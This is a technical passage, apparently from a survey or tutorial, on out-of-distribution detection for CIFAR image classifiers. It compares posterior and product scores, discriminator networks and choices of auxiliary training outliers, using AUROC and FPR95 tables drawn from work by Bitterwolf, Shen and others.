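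The network failed even on smoother noise. When Bitterwolf and colleagues blurred uniform noise images with a Gaussian filter, its AUROC fell from 1 to 0.471. It had probably learned to detect abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which blurring removes. Its loss came close to zero within the first few passes through the data, so learning anything else could barely reduce the loss further.

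### Training against house numbers

Real images can also be too narrow a choice. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used SVHN house numbers as the training outliers for CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC for the joint network and for a classifier with an extra class:

| Test outliers | Joint, s1 | Joint, s2 | Extra class, s1 | Extra class, s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (as in training) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
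| Classrooms | 0.373 | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| Uniform noise | 0.386 | 0.997 | 0.583 | 0.911 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.552 | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.887 |
| Tiny Images | 0.657 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| OpenImages | 0.486 | 0.824 | 0.780 | 0.830 |
| Faces | 0.651 | 0.821 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Average without house numbers | 0.585 | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.896 |

The two columns for s1 have the same optimum, and both networks detect house numbers perfectly. But their averages on other outliers differ by 0.25. One possible reason is that the extra class shares a softmax with the known classes. An unfamiliar image with low logits for all the known classes therefore gets a lower s1, even if it looks nothing like a house number. The joint network's discriminator has a separate output, so the class logits do not affect its score directly.

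For the joint network, s2 does much better than s1, but the discriminator contributes almost nothing to the improvement. The largest class probability alone averages 0.901, compared with 0.902 for s2. (The paper's results for a plain classifier in this experiment appear to be copied from another table with the columns shifted, so they cannot serve as a baseline.)

For the extra-class network, s1 has the better average FPR95 (54.3%, against 63.0% for s2), but s2 has the better average AUROC. Much of this discrepancy comes from uniform noise, which accounts for more than three quarters of the difference in average AUROC. With s2, the AUROC on noise is 0.911, which means that a noise image outscores only about 9% of inliers on average. But the FPR95 threshold is set so that only 5% of inliers score below it, and 98.5% of noise images score above it. With s1, 100% do, so the large improvement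 in AUROC barely affects FPR95.

Class confidence helps less when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution. The joint network's average AUROC is 0.556 with s1 and 0.730 with s2. Against uniform noise, s2 reaches only 0.413, because the classifier also assigns high confidence to the noise.

### Near and far test outliers

OpenImages is a much broader set of training outliers, but s1 and s2 still have different weaknesses. The table shows FPR95, in per cent, for a plain classifier and for two methods trained on OpenImages:

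| Inliers | Test outliers | Plain classifier | Extra class, s1 | Extra class, s2 | Outlier exposure, s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 53.4 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 93.9 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 77.4 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
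| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5 | 11.6 | 37.1 | 47.4 |

s1 is the best score for detecting house numbers, which look very different from the inliers. It is worse than a plain classifier that never trained on outliers when the outliers come from the other CIFAR set. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, no outlier-trained method beats the plain classifier at detecting CIFAR-10. The methods have similar average results, but these averages combine large gains on far outliers with small gains or losses on near ones.

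The differences between s1 and s2 on CIFAR-10 are not due to chance. Over five runs, FPR95 against CIFAR-100 was 73.0% with s1 and 55.4% with s2, with standard deviations below two points. Against house numbers, it was 3.9% with s1 and 8.5% with s2, with standard deviations of about one point.

Results from a stand-alone discriminator trained on CIFAR-100 and OpenImages may help explain why s1 does so badly on near outliers. The discriminator separated held-out images from these two sources almost perfectly, but its AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was 0.501. It probably relied on something that the two CIFAR sets share and OpenImages lacks, such as how people selected and cropped the photographs.

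The results with Tiny Images as the training outliers support this explanation. Both CIFAR sets come from that collection, so the network can no longer distinguish the outliers by how the photographs were selected. For the extra-class network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 against CIFAR-100 fell to 24.8% with s1 and 24.1% with s2. However, Tiny Images may contain more objects like those in CIFAR-100, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

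### Which score is safer

The product score is never higher than the posterior score, since s2 = g · m and m is at most 1. Whether the extra factor helps depends on which inputs it lowers. Suppose that a trained network gives these estimates:

| Input | g | m | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear inlier | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Ambiguous inlier | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Outlier like those in training | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
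| Unfamiliar outlier, class unclear | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar outlier, class seems clear | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Both scores detect the outlier that resembles the training outliers. Only s2 can detect the unfamiliar outlier with an unclear class, and only if ambiguous inliers make up no more than 5% of all inliers. Otherwise, a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers can be no higher than 0.40, and the detector accepts this outlier. Neither score detects the last outlier. The rules that add class risk to the outlier-to-inlier ratio cannot detect it either, because they use the same two estimates.

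This fits the results. On CIFAR-10, where most inliers have a clear class, s2 lowers FPR95 on near outliers by 17 points and raises it on house numbers by only five. On CIFAR-100, where many inliers are ambiguous, it lowers FPR95 on near outliers by nine points but raises it on house numbers by 25.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2, from either an extra-class or a joint network, as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown. For the extra-class network trained on OpenImages, with either CIFAR set as the in-distribution, their own results support this by AUROC but not by FPR95. On any one test set, choosing s2 over s1 lowers AUROC by at most 0.069, while choosing s1 over s2 can lower it by 0.144. But choosing s2 can raise FPR95 by 25 points, compared with at most 17 for s1.

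The score s2 also does worse than s1 on average when class labels are scarce. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-100 inliers had labels, the joint network's average FPR95 was 16 points higher with s2 than with s1. More than four fifths of that difference came from uniform noise, where FPR95 was 85.5% with s2 and 6.2% with s1. With CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, s2 was still slightly better, at 88.6% compared with 93.1%.

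*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes failures of class confidence that can also affect s2. Photographs that show objects from several known classes have low confidence, so s2 may reject them even when the discriminator correctly treats them as inliers. Striped textures get about as much confidence as inliers do, so s2 can detect them only if the discriminator does.

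The advice is therefore reasonable for an accurate classifier that may encounter new classes of the same kind of data. If many inliers are ambiguous and the likely outliers look very different from them, s1 is better. An extra-class or joint network provides both scores, so an engineer can switch between them without retraining.

### Choosing auxiliary outliers

Better training outliers can improve detection far more than a change of score. The following AUROCs are for discriminators trained on CIFAR-10 and different outliers, then tested on CIFAR-100:

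| Training outliers | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-10 images with 10% of pixels changed | 0.471 |
| House numbers | 0.552 |
| OpenImages | 0.683 |
| Tiny Images | 0.948 |

The first two are stand-alone discriminators and the others belong to joint networks, so small differences mean little. But closeness to the inliers is not enough. The altered CIFAR-10 images are closer to the inliers, pixel by pixel, than any other set in the table, yet a network can detect them by their odd pixels without learning anything about their content. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude from their experience that a good set should be large, consist mainly of natural images and cover many kinds of content.

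Recent experiments suggest that similarity between the training and test outliers matters more than how far either is from the inliers. In the experiment on keyboards and porcupines in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, for example, the extra class worked well only for test classes that resembled the training outliers.

The results in *AOE* are consistent with this. Its training outliers for CIFAR-100 came from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Outlier exposure lowered FPR95 by 24 points on near outliers but by only four on far ones, the opposite of the pattern with OpenImages. One of the two near test sets contained other images from Tiny ImageNet, and the other was CIFAR-10. The near average of 30.7% could therefore combine very different error rates, such as almost zero on Tiny ImageNet and about 61% on CIFAR-10.

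Training on broad outliers can also improve detection of near outliers but slightly worsen detection of far ones. Shen and colleagues trained their subspace method on ImageNet-1K, with images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection as outliers. Its FPR95 was 41.2% on near outliers and 31.5% on far ones, compared with 71.2% and 27.9% for a feature-based detector that used no outliers. In *AOE*'s experiments on 200 ImageNet classes, with 800 others as training outliers, outlier exposure raised AUROC on near outliers from 0.833 to 0.845 but lowered it on far outliers from 0.901 to 0.882.

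Several methods try to make existing outliers more useful by modifying them. MixOE blends them with inliers, DOE transforms them to make them harder to detect, and DAL searches for nearby variations that the detector handles worst. *AOE* reports these FPR95 values:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 |
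| Unmodified | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 |
| MixOE | 51.5 | 33.8 | 55.2 | 63.9 |
| DOE | 20.4 | 15.6 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| DAL | 20.9 | 21.4 | 35.3 | 47.3 |

Modifying the training outliers helped only on far test outliers for CIFAR-100, where DOE and DAL lowered FPR95 by seven to nine points. MixOE did no better than training without outliers. But in Shen and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, MixOE scored 13.6%, about the same as ordinary outlier exposure at 13.8%. DivOE, which makes small adversarial changes to the outliers, reached 11.7%. The benefit of harder outliers seems to depend heavily on the dataset and training procedure.

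Inliers and training outliers also need the same image processing. Otherwise a network can learn to recognise the processing instead of the content, as happened when the two sets were resized with different interpolation methods. An engineer can check for this by applying the outliers' processing to held-out inliers and seeing whether the detector rejects many more of them.
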